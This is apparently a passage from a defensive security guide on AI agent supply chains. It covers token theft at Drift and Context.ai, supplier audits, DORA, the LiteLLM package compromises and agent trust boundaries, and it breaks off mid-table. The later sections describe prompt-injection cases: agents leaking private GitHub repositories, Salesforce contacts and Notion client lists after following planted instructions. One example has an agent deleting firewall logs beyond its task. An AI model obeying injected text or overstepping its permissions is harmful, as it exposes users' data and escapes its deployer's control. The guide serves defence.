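Shorter token lifetimes help less than their popularity suggests. After a second supplier, Gainsight, lost its customers' Salesforce tokens in autumn 2025, it recommended limiting how long refresh tokens stay valid. Salesforce went further and told all its software partners on 27 May 2026 to adopt new controls by 25 June, according to one of them, Lightico (2026). Docusign (2026), which was still rolling out the controls in early August, lists four: protection against interception during login, a 30-day limit on unused refresh tokens, rotation of refresh tokens, and a list of internet addresses from which a refresh token will work.

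The 30-day limit would have done little for Cloudflare, because a chat agent in daily use keeps its tokens active and the attacker needed only five days between the first login and the export. Rotating refresh tokens is better. As Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* explains, each exchange cancels the old refresh token and issues a new one, so a stolen copy stops working the next time the real supplier uses its own. If the thief uses the stolen token first, the thief gets the new one and the supplier's connection breaks. The broken connection is at least a warning, if someone investigates it instead of just reconnecting. An attacker still inside the supplier's systems can also copy each new token as it arrives.

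Platforms have different requirements for access tokens. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* exempts custom apps and every app created before April 1, 2026. A deployer therefore has to ask about each connection rather than assume the platform's newest rule covers it.

Restricting the internet addresses from which tokens could be used stopped the Drift attack at Okta, which sells login systems and used Drift. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from approved addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how the attacker tried to use a valid stolen token from an unlisted address and failed. Drift had published its addresses before the attack, so other customers could have set the same restriction. Few companies do because, as Okta's security chief David Bradbury told CyberScoop, the limits have to be configured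 by hand with help from every supplier. Some suppliers advise against them. Conga's setup guide for a product that collects signatures tells customers to relax the address restriction because Conga's address can change, and to keep refresh tokens valid until revoked.

An address check must also apply every time somebody uses the token. According to an Okta support page, Okta's login product checks the address only when a user first logs in, so later requests with a refresh token can come from anywhere. Before relying on the restriction, the insurer should test it by using a real token from an unapproved address.

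A more precise method ties the token to a secret key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes one version. The supplier's software creates a private and a public key, and the login service links the token to the public key. The supplier signs a short proof with the private key for every request, and the receiving service rejects the token if the proof doesn't match, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

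Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that the protection fails if the thief also takes the private key. Drift's attacker was inside the environment that gave access to the tokens, so the method would have worked only if Drift had kept its keys somewhere harder to copy, such as a hardware security module. Even then, an attacker might have sent requests from Drift's own servers, which would also have defeated an address list. Both controls would still have forced the attacker to steal the data from within Drift's systems, where Salesloft had some chance of noticing.

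### Context.ai and one employee's consent

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, could not have prevented its April 2026 breach by auditing its suppliers, because the breach came through Context.ai, a software company that was not one of them. In June 2025, Context.ai had released an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could make documents and presentations and act in a user's other accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee do this without anyone else's approval.

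Trend Micro traces the breach at Context.ai to password-stealing malware around February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon systems, shut those systems down, hired investigators and informed one customer. It did not conclude until April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. Those systems held *environment variables*, the settings in which customers often store passwords and keys. The attacker decrypted the ones that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel found that this affected a limited subset of customers, and later identified a few more. It closed the incident on 16 October.

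As a first defence, a company can change its settings to require an administrator's approval for any application that asks for access to work email, files or calendars, and to refuse broad requests automatically. It also needs to review the applications employees have already approved. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that Google Workspace administrators could search for it, and the same search will show every other application with access.

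Nobody has a good count of the AI services that companies use without keeping a record of them. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) gives figures from Reco, which sells software for finding and controlling agents. In the environments Reco studied, about 1,280 products from outside suppliers contained AI, and only some 282 of them, or 22%, used *single sign-on*, which routes logins through the company's central identity system. The remaining thousand do not appear in that system by default. These figures may overstate the number of unrecorded services, because Reco has an interest in a large number and a product outside single sign-on may still be in the purchasing department's files. They may also understate it, because a supplier can add an agent to a product that the company approved years ago. The article's example is Slack Code, a coding agent added to the Slack chat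 service in August 2026, which users can bring into any conversation.

To make its own count, the insurer can compare three lists: the applications that staff have connected to work accounts, its invoices and card payments, and network traffic to AI services. Anything that appears on only one list needs a named owner or should lose its access.

### Auditing a supplier whose code is closed

The insurer cannot read the connector's code, but it can check for most of what went wrong at Drift. It should begin with a *data-flow map* based on the tokens rather than the sales contract. For each token, the map shows which system it opens, which permissions it carries, who approved it and where the data goes next. Drift's customers could list their connections on its settings page, but many must have learned only in late August how many they had. The map should also record what the data actually contains.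 Cloudflare never asked customers for passwords in support cases, but some supplied them. An insurer's claim notes may well include bank details and medical histories. The insurer should scan the notes for credentials and delete any it finds. If the agent can work without the notes, the connector should have no access to them.

Standard questionnaires cover *token storage* worst. A supplier can answer yes to "Are tokens encrypted?" even if the decryption key is on the same server, where encryption gives little protection. Arcade, which sells a competing way to connect agents to other services, argues that Context.ai must have had this problem or a similar one, since the stolen tokens worked. It is better to ask where the key is, which employees and programs can use it, and whether a person with access to the code account could reach it. The insurer can also ask about the measures that Clari/Salesloft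 says it took after the attack. The company got rid of personal access tokens and outside collaborators on GitHub, removed secrets from its code, isolated the points where Drift connects to other services and improved its logs. The insurer should ask to see such controls in a live demonstration.

A supplier's subcontractors may hold the same data, and the list of subcontractors keeps changing. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new subcontractors for services that include Drift, among them the chatbot company Ada. Context.ai relied on another company's service to let its agents act in users' accounts. When the Drift theft became public, Sophos asked three of its own subcontractors whether they were affected, and one had still not confirmed by the time of its September notice. The contract should require the connector's supplier to give notice before adding a subcontractor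 and to state whether that subcontractor will be able to use the insurer's token.

*Test reports* are useful only for the systems the test covered. A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, may cover the supplier's website but leave out the code account where the Drift intrusion began. The insurer should ask what the testers were allowed to attack, when they did it, and whether anyone confirmed the repairs. Clari, which now shares a trust site with Salesloft, hired an outside firm to examine its login and authorisation controls specifically. For a supplier that holds tokens, this is more useful than a broad annual test. A year is also a long time between tests. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that agents run by a security start-up, under an authorised disclosure programme, got into Anthropic's sales, staff and IT systems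 through other companies' software. Anthropic confirmed the access but disputes how serious the findings were.

The insurer needs *logs* from both ends of the connection. Its own database should record the time, IP address and amount of data for every request made with the connector's token. The supplier should also provide logs that the insurer can collect automatically, which Okta lists among the minimum requirements for its own suppliers. These logs are far more useful if the supplier connects only from fixed IP addresses. Salesloft told customers to treat any successful use of a Drift token from an address not on its list as suspect, and a company that already had an alert for this could have detected the attacker's first login. The insurer should keep its copy of the logs where neither the supplier nor someone with a stolen token can delete it.

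A *revocation drill* shows whether the insurer can cut the connection without the supplier's help. On an ordinary weekend, someone announces that the connector's token has been stolen. The staff on duty must cancel it at the database, end any open sessions, show that the old token no longer works and issue a new one. In the Drift incident, Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other applications with API keys had to revoke these one by one in each application. Cloudflare also disabled the Drift user account and removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions from its computers. The drill helps limit what a thief can take on the second day, but it will not stop a theft that takes three minutes.

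An *exit test* checks whether the insurer can cope with a longer absence. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September 2025 and brought it back on 16 September without some of its integrations. Salesforce had also disconnected the main Salesloft product as a precaution, although investigators found no sign of malicious activity in it. Users of that product could still make calls and send emails, but their activity stopped reaching Salesforce and they had to import contacts from files. The insurer should process a day's claims with the connector switched off to learn whether its staff can keep up. It should also retrieve its data in a format that another supplier can read.

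Ending a contract with a supplier does not revoke the access tokens it holds. Vercel warned its customers that deleting their accounts would not eliminate the risk from stolen keys, because the keys might still give access to other systems. When Secureworks, which Sophos owns, stopped using Drift in April 2025, it handled this properly by removing the service and all of its integrations together.

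### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 establish

Suppliers often respond to these questions with certificates. Clari/Salesloft now advertises on its site an annual outside audit, an annual penetration test and a vulnerability reporting programme, but a customer could know all of this without knowing where Drift keeps its tokens.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | An independent accountant found the design of the described controls suitable on one date | Whether staff follow them |
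| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | The accountant also tested samples over a period, usually three to twelve months | Everything outside the described system, and everything since the period ended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has a management system for AI, with assigned duties, risk assessments and regular reviews | Whether a particular product is secure, or how it stores tokens |
| Penetration test | Named testers looked for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems | Systems outside the agreement, and later changes |

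SOC 2 is the more useful of the two for a connector, but only to someone who reads the whole report. The supplier writes the system description that the auditor examines, so the insurer has to check that it includes the connector, the code account and the token store. The insurer should then read the list of exceptions, where the auditor records controls that failed. Readers often skip the list of controls that the customer must operate, such as removing old users, without which the supplier's own controls may not work. They also often skip the list of subcontractors whose controls the audit did not cover.

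A clean audit report would not have ruled out the Drift theft. An auditor can confirm from a sample that the company reviews access every quarter and still not find one stolen developer key, and a report on the first half of 2025 would probably have appeared after the attack. ISO 42001 is even less relevant because it deals with how an organisation manages AI, including its effects on people. A company could meet that standard while keeping customers' tokens in a poorly protected database.

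These documents do save work, because they suggest that the supplier has policies, assigns responsibility and lets outsiders check. A supplier with none of these documents needs a much longer audit. The insurer can accept a recent Type 2 report as evidence on staff vetting or backups, and spend its own time on the token.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made much of this a legal duty for banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. The insurer in the example pays in pounds, so the Act would bind only a subsidiary authorised in the EU, but its requirements are a good model for firms outside its scope.

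Each firm must keep a *register* of all its contracts for information technology services and show which ones support a critical or important function. The supervisor can ask for it at any time. A firm that keeps the register well will know on the first day of a Drift-style incident whether it is a customer of the affected supplier. But the register won't include a service like Context.ai that one employee joined in a few clicks, so the firm has to use its list of connected applications to find those.

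The Act also requires every contract to state where the supplier will process and store data, and to provide for the return of the data when the contract ends. The contract must also oblige the supplier to help during an incident, at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The insurer should treat its connector as supporting a critical or important function, because its claims agent cannot pay a claim without looking up the policy.

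*Exit plans* are compulsory for the same services. The firm must identify alternatives, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The supplier must keep the service running through a transition period. Drift's eleven days offline show that a supplier may be unable to do this when its customers' tokens have just been stolen, since it may have to switch everything off at once.

The Act also provides for direct oversight of the suppliers on which the financial sector depends most. The European supervisory authorities designate these suppliers, and a lead overseer can demand information from them, inspect them and make recommendations. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the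 cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that supplies a sales chat agent is unlikely ever to be designated, even if it holds many access tokens.

### Small customers and large suppliers

A right to audit is of little use to a customer if the supplier can do without its business. A regional insurer, for example, may invoke its audit clause and receive only a link to the supplier's trust site. Larger customers have trouble too. Okta admits that some of its suppliers still lack the security features it requires, two years after it began to insist on them.

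The standard reply is the *pooled audit*, in which several customers of one supplier appoint a joint team, share the cost and receive the same findings. The supplier also benefits, because it handles one inspection instead of a separate one for each customer. The detailed rules under DORA allow pooled audits and also let firms use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, though for critical or important functions a firm may not rely on those alone over time. European banks and insurers already audit the big cloud companies together through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

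Pooled audits work best for suppliers that many regulated firms share. They help much less with mid-sized suppliers such as Drift, which was large enough to ignore one customer but served so many industries that no obvious group existed to organise an audit. A joint team also examines only what the customers have in common, so it will not discover that this insurer gave the connector permission to export the whole database or never switched on the address restriction.

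The company that runs the platform may have more power over suppliers than any group of customers. Salesforce gave its partners about four weeks to change how they handle tokens, which few audit clauses could achieve. A small customer can benefit by choosing suppliers that connect through a strict platform and asking each one which of the new rules it has applied.

If the supplier refuses an audit, won't state its addresses and offers only a certificate, the insurer's last resort is to give it less data. The insurer can create a separate, read-only copy of its database containing only the policy number, cover and contact details of customers who have an open claim, and connect the supplier to that. A thief with the token would then get a few thousand current records, which is still a reportable breach, but not the bank details and medical notes of everyone the insurer has ever covered.

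## A shared gateway to several model providers: LiteLLM

The insurer's gateway holds the keys to both of its model providers, and every prompt and reply passes through it, whereas the supplier of the insurer's connector holds one access token. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls LiteLLM the most popular open-source gateway. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026.

### What a gateway does

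A gateway gives an organisation's programs a single place to send their model requests. It picks a provider, converts the request into that provider's format, adds the provider's key and returns the reply. *Routing* means choosing a model for each request, perhaps a cheap one to sort the post and a stronger one to assess a claim. *Fallback* means trying another provider when the first is down or overloaded. The gateway also logs requests, tracks each team's spending and cuts a team off when it reaches its limit.

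A provider only answers requests that carry a valid key, so the gateway needs a key for every provider. It keeps these keys in its database and usually gives programs a *virtual key* that works only at the gateway. This protects the providers' keys from a careless developer, but a thief can get them all by breaking into the gateway alone.

In April 2026 LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed an SQL injection flaw in how the gateway checked virtual keys. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the gateway inserted the caller's key directly into the text of a database query, a mistake that parameterised queries prevent. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) describes attackers probing for the tables of virtual keys and provider credentials about 36 hours after the disclosure. Some gateways take even less skill to break into. Of roughly 3,000 that Shriki's team found on the open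 internet, nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or needed no login.

### The March 2026 compromise

The first malicious release of LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known weaknesses. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used a stolen token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on, according to Akamai (2026). LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy without pinning its version. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that every step of that system shared one environment, which also contained the long-lived keys for publishing new versions. The scanner could therefore read those keys, although it didn't need them.

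On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They did not change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

The malware gathered cloud credentials, server login keys, database passwords and environment variables, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the attack was discovered because a bug made each copy of the malware start another until an engineer's computer crashed. A tool-server plugin in the Cursor code editor had brought in LiteLLM as a dependency, without the engineer choosing to install it.

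LiteLLM's *Security Update* gives about 40 minutes for how long the packages were available, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is much more credible. PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, when the packages had already gone by LiteLLM's account. The download count is also too high for 40 minutes. LiteLLM's usual 15–20 million installations a week come to at most 80,000 in that time, even if every one had fetched a malicious version. A company that searched its installation records for only those 40 minutes could have missed an infection, though LiteLLM did tell users to check everything installed until 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload.

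Far fewer organisations reported harm than were exposed. FutureSearch said it suffered minimal damage. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed a breach and called itself one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. Even in Mercor's case, the link between the LiteLLM attack and the stolen data is incomplete. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed the theft, but SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody has explained how the group got the data. In August the security firm CloudSEK matched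 files captured by the attackers to more than 2,500 organisations, but The Hacker News (2026) stresses that this figure measures potential exposure, not the number of victims.

### The October 2026 compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its release system, adopted short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images, the ready-to-run copies of the gateway. In October, an attacker used one old key to bypass all of these measures.

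On 27 May LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents. Staff soon removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how the attacker used the key on 10 October to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The agents only needed permission to propose code changes, but the token had all the owner's permissions. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

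A LiteLLM release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a device in the office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the release repository's protections, redirected the repository to malicious code, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that LiteLLM's official system built and signed the result. This malware also took the provider keys from the gateway's database.

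The official Docker image had been safe in March because it pinned its dependencies. In October it was infected too, and it stayed available almost an hour longer than the PyPI package because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, puts the downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

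### The arithmetic of shared failure

One unrevoked key led to the tokens that satisfied both halves of LiteLLM's two-person rule, so the rule did not provide two independent controls. A deployer's own defences can have the same hidden weakness, and a short calculation shows how much it matters.

Suppose the insurer has three controls to stop its agent from following instructions in a PDF to pay a fraudster. A filter in the gateway checks for injected instructions, a second model reviews each proposed payment, and odd requests in the gateway's log trigger an alert. Each control misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three miss the same attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

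However, all three controls rely on the gateway. The filter runs inside it, the second model gets its requests through it, and the alert reads its log. If the attacker controls the gateway in 2% of attacks, all three controls fail together in those cases. In the other 98% they work as before, so the total miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%. That is about 21 times the miss rate for independent controls.

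| Arrangement | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 0.1% |
| Three controls that all rely on the gateway | 2.1% |
| Four controls that all rely on the gateway | 2.01% |
| Three controls, one of them outside the gateway | 0.3% |

Adding a fourth control of the same kind barely lowers the miss rate. Moving one of the existing three outside the gateway cuts it by a factor of seven, because that control still catches 90% of attacks when the gateway has failed. The 2% figure is invented and may be too high, but even a shared failure in one attack out of a thousand would double the miss rate expected from three independent controls. The insurer should therefore list what each control depends on before buying another.

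### Do several model providers make an agent safer?

Continuity is the best reason to have more than one provider. If one has an outage, withdraws a model or closes the insurer's account, the insurer can keep processing claims through another. But the gateway is itself a single point of failure. After the March attack, LiteLLM paused new releases, and even users with two providers depended on that one project for fixes.

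A second provider also means another key to protect, another contract, another company that receives customers' documents and possibly more software. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python package that the model developer Mistral supplies for connecting to its service. A gateway helped in this case because LiteLLM contacts Mistral directly and never installs the package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack.

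Safeguards differ between providers too. One model may resist most injected instructions while another follows them, so testing the first gives only weak evidence about the second. An attacker who can make the first model fail, for example by sending a document that is too long for it, may be able to choose which model reads the attack.

The other supposed gain is that a second company's model can check the first. This works to the extent that the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a provider or an architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and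 more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

These studies used older models and mostly tested them on exam questions, so the 60% should not be used directly to calculate the risk from prompt injection. The figure is also how often two models agree when both are wrong, which differs from the chance that the second fails when the first does. It still shows that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. If the insurer paid every claim on which both models agreed, many of their joint mistakes would go through without an alert.

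The insurer can measure the overlap for its own task by giving both models the same 500 test estimates, each with a planted instruction, and counting the failures. If each model failed on 20 estimates and the failures were independent, they would share fewer than one failure on average. If they shared ten, the second model would catch only half of the first one's failures, though that may still justify its price.

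### Designing around the gateway

Each of the insurer's agents should have its own virtual key and its own key at each provider. If someone steals the claims agent's key, staff can cancel it without stopping the agent that answers general enquiries, and the provider's usage records will show which agent's key the thief used. The insurer should set spending caps in its provider accounts as well as in the gateway, because a compromised gateway may not enforce its own caps. Separate keys do not help much if a thief copies the gateway's whole database, so the insurer can run a second gateway with its own database for its riskiest agents.

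If the credentials had been short-lived, many of those stolen in the first hours of the October theft would have expired before the attacker tried them. Some providers issue only permanent keys, which the insurer should replace on a schedule and after any suspected exposure. It should then confirm that the provider rejects the old key, as in the revocation drill. LiteLLM would have learned from such a test in May that its master key still worked.

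The gateway needs to reach only the model providers and its own database. Both malicious releases sent stolen data to domains containing LiteLLM's name. A person reading a log might well accept those domains, but a firewall that allowed only the providers' addresses would have blocked them. The build machines and developers' computers that install the package need similar limits. LiteLLM can also manage an agent's tools and its connections to other agents. The insurer should not use it for the payment tool or the customer database, because the same theft would then expose the keys to those as well. The gateway will still receive any customer data in the prompts, so the agent should include only what a task requires.

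The gateway can alter replies as well as read them, so some checks must be outside its control. If an attacker changes "ask for a second quote" to "pay £1,900", the harness cannot detect that the model didn't write it, but the payment company's limit and its list of registered repairers still apply. The harness should also keep its own log of requests, which staff can compare with each provider's usage records. Requests that appear only in the provider's records suggest that someone else is using the key.

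The insurer should approve each backup model in advance, under a contract that covers claims data. A backup may be slower or less capable, but it must have the same filters, tool permissions, spending limits and logging as the first model. If no approved model is available, the agent should stop and pass the claim to a person. If the gateway switches models halfway through a claim, the second model may repeat a payment that the first issued just before its connection failed. The payment tool should therefore refuse a second payment with the same claim and invoice number.

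To test these safeguards, the insurer can block its main provider for an hour on an ordinary working day and submit invented claims, some with planted instructions, some above the payment limit and one interrupted just after payment. It should then repeat the test with the gateway switched off. Some firms will want an emergency connection directly to one provider, with a key stored elsewhere and the same limits at the payment tool. They should build and test it in advance, because staff who improvise one during an outage are likely to paste a permanent key into the agent's settings and leave it there.

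## Setting a trust boundary for each capability: the GitHub tool-server leak

The attacks on Drift, LiteLLM and ClawHub's users all relied on a malicious package or a stolen credential. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs got an agent to publish its user's private data without using either. Every part worked as its maker intended, so an audit of each supplier would have found nothing wrong. The leak was possible because the agent had several capabilities at once, each acceptable on its own.

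### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub, a site where developers store code in public or private *repositories*, offers a tool server that lets an agent work in a user's account. Anyone can file *issues*, such as bug reports, on a public repository, and the owner may well want an agent to sort through them.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers put instructions for an agent in an issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions into the private repositories and copied what it found into a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

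Reading issues, opening private files and proposing changes are ordinary tasks for a coding agent. The tool server could reach the private repositories because it acted through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

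GitHub could not fix this by patching the server, because the code had no bug. Invariant Labs, which sold security software for agents, proposed a check between the agent and the server that stops a session from accessing a second repository. The rule is crude, but it would have blocked this leak when the agent first tried to access a private repository, and it doesn't need to judge whether any text is malicious. In August, GitHub (2025) announced a narrower measure that would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan would probably have missed a salary, which doesn't look like an access token.

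### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a rule for spotting such combinations. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against any agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data.

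GitHub's tool server provided all three by itself. More often, a user creates the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, so no single supplier can prevent it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a 2019 rule for programmers working on Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within one session:

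- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context, the agent may not act autonomously under Meta's rule. The agent then needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

| What the agent combines | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
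|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text and private data, with no way to send or change anything | Allowed | Allowed |
| Private data and a way to send it, with input only from trusted people | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outsiders' text and a way to send or change things, with no private data or sensitive system | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outsiders' text, private data and a way to change records, but no way to send anything out | Not covered | Needs supervision |
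| Outsiders' text, private data and a way to send it out | Avoid | Needs supervision |

The fourth row shows the main advantage of Meta's rule. Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction to pay a fraudster steals no data, but Meta's rule applies because the payment account is a sensitive system and a payment changes state.

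Willison, posting on a forum as simonw (2025), soon objected to the third row, arguing that untrusted input and the power to change state can cause harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads claimants' messages and can cancel inspections could cancel all of them. Meta itself warns that following the rule is not enough protection.

The one-session limit leaves another gap, because memory can carry an outsider's text into the next session. The insurer should treat memory as an untrusted input unless only trusted sources can write to it.

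### Agents that need all three properties

The most common complaint about both rules is that they exclude much of what people want agents to do. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks few people appreciate how much the trifecta restricts agents. Even an email assistant has to read strangers' messages, search the inbox and send replies. Meta admits that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background work where a human check would be disruptive or ineffective.

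A designer can often narrow a property instead of removing it. Meta's email assistant could process messages only from trusted senders, or it could write freely to trusted recipients but have a person check drafts to anyone else. Willison (2026) considers the outbound channel the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. Malicious text can still mislead the model, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's security chief said that users lose some functionality in this mode and that it is for people at higher risk.

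Some developers think better defences have made the trifecta less important. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of its coding agent, so an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in this mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such check could stop a seemingly normal software package whose setup instructions include running a second, malicious package.

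The result is impressive, but it cannot show that the risk is zero. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and ten runs of one scenario are not independent. The testers had also tuned their attacks to an older model. According to Willison, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers adapt to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, the attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The insurer should use such a check in addition to restricting the agent's capabilities.

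### A record for each capability

Before applying either rule, the insurer has to know which properties each capability gives the agent. A short record with six entries is enough.

1. **What it reads.** List everything the credential can open, even if the task needs only part of it. For the GitHub server, this would have been every repository the user's token could reach.
2. **Who can write what it returns.** Internal records often contain outsiders' text. Willison describes an attack in which researchers from Noma Security planted instructions in Salesforce through a public enquiry form. When an employee asked the Salesforce agent about that enquiry, it leaked other people's contact details.
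3. **What it can change or send.** Include spending, publishing and deleting, and look for outbound channels that seem to be read-only. In another case that Willison describes, hidden white text in a PDF told an agent in Notion, an office application, to put a list of clients into a web address and pass it to the search tool. The attacker's server could then record the list.
4. **Whether anyone can undo the effect.** Write down who can do it and how long they have.
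5. **Whose credential it uses.** The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them because its own permissions allow this. The tool should have checked the employee's permissions as well.
6. **Who can alter it.** The supplier audit provides this answer.

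A model can draft the record from the tools' descriptions, but someone should check it against the sandbox run. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that classified tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of rules that should always block certain kinds of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools those rules covered. Those descriptions were honest, and a malicious supplier could write misleading ones.

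This is the insurer's record before it makes any changes:

| Capability | Reads | Who can write what it returns | Can change or send | Can anyone undo it? | Credential | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Every prompt and reply | The model providers and, through injection, anyone whose text is in a prompt | Sends prompts to two providers | No | The insurer's key at each provider | The project's maintainers and the model providers |
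| PDF skill | One uploaded estimate | Claimants and garages | One text file | Yes | None | The publisher, if the insurer accepts an update |
| Database connector | All customer records | Staff, and customers through claim notes | Edits to records | Yes, from the change history | An access token that the supplier holds | The supplier, at any time |
| Email server | The message it is sending | The developer | An email to any address | No | The insurer's email account | The developer, if the insurer accepts an update |
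| Payment tool | Payment status | The payment company, and payees through reference fields | Payments up to £2,000 to registered repairers | Rarely | The insurer's payment key | The payment company |
| Repair firm's agent | Claim details it receives | The repair firm, and anyone who can mislead its agent | Messages to the firm, including agreed prices | No | The repair firm's own | The repair firm and its suppliers |
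| Agent's memory | Notes on earlier claims | Anyone whose text the agent has summarised | Notes for later sessions | Yes, if the insurer keeps old versions | The harness's own | The insurer |

### Tracing the paths

The record shows four main entrances for outsiders' text: estimates, replies from the repair firm, customer records and memory. There are five main exits: email, messages to the repair firm, payments, edits to records and new notes in memory. Because one agent has all of these capabilities, text from any entrance could make it read the customer database and then use any exit. That makes 20 paths, but the insurer can remove several at once, since closing an exit removes four and closing an entrance removes five.

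To trace a path, the insurer starts at an entrance and writes down what the agent could read next and what it could then do. It should keep going until no new steps appear, because some steps are easy to miss. For example, suppose the email tool can write only to the address in the customer's record. An agent that can edit the record could still email a stranger by changing the address first.

The insurer should then trace the paths again, leaving out the private data, because the most expensive path may go straight from an estimate to a payment. Willison objected to Meta's rule on similar grounds.

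| Path | How the insurer cuts it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
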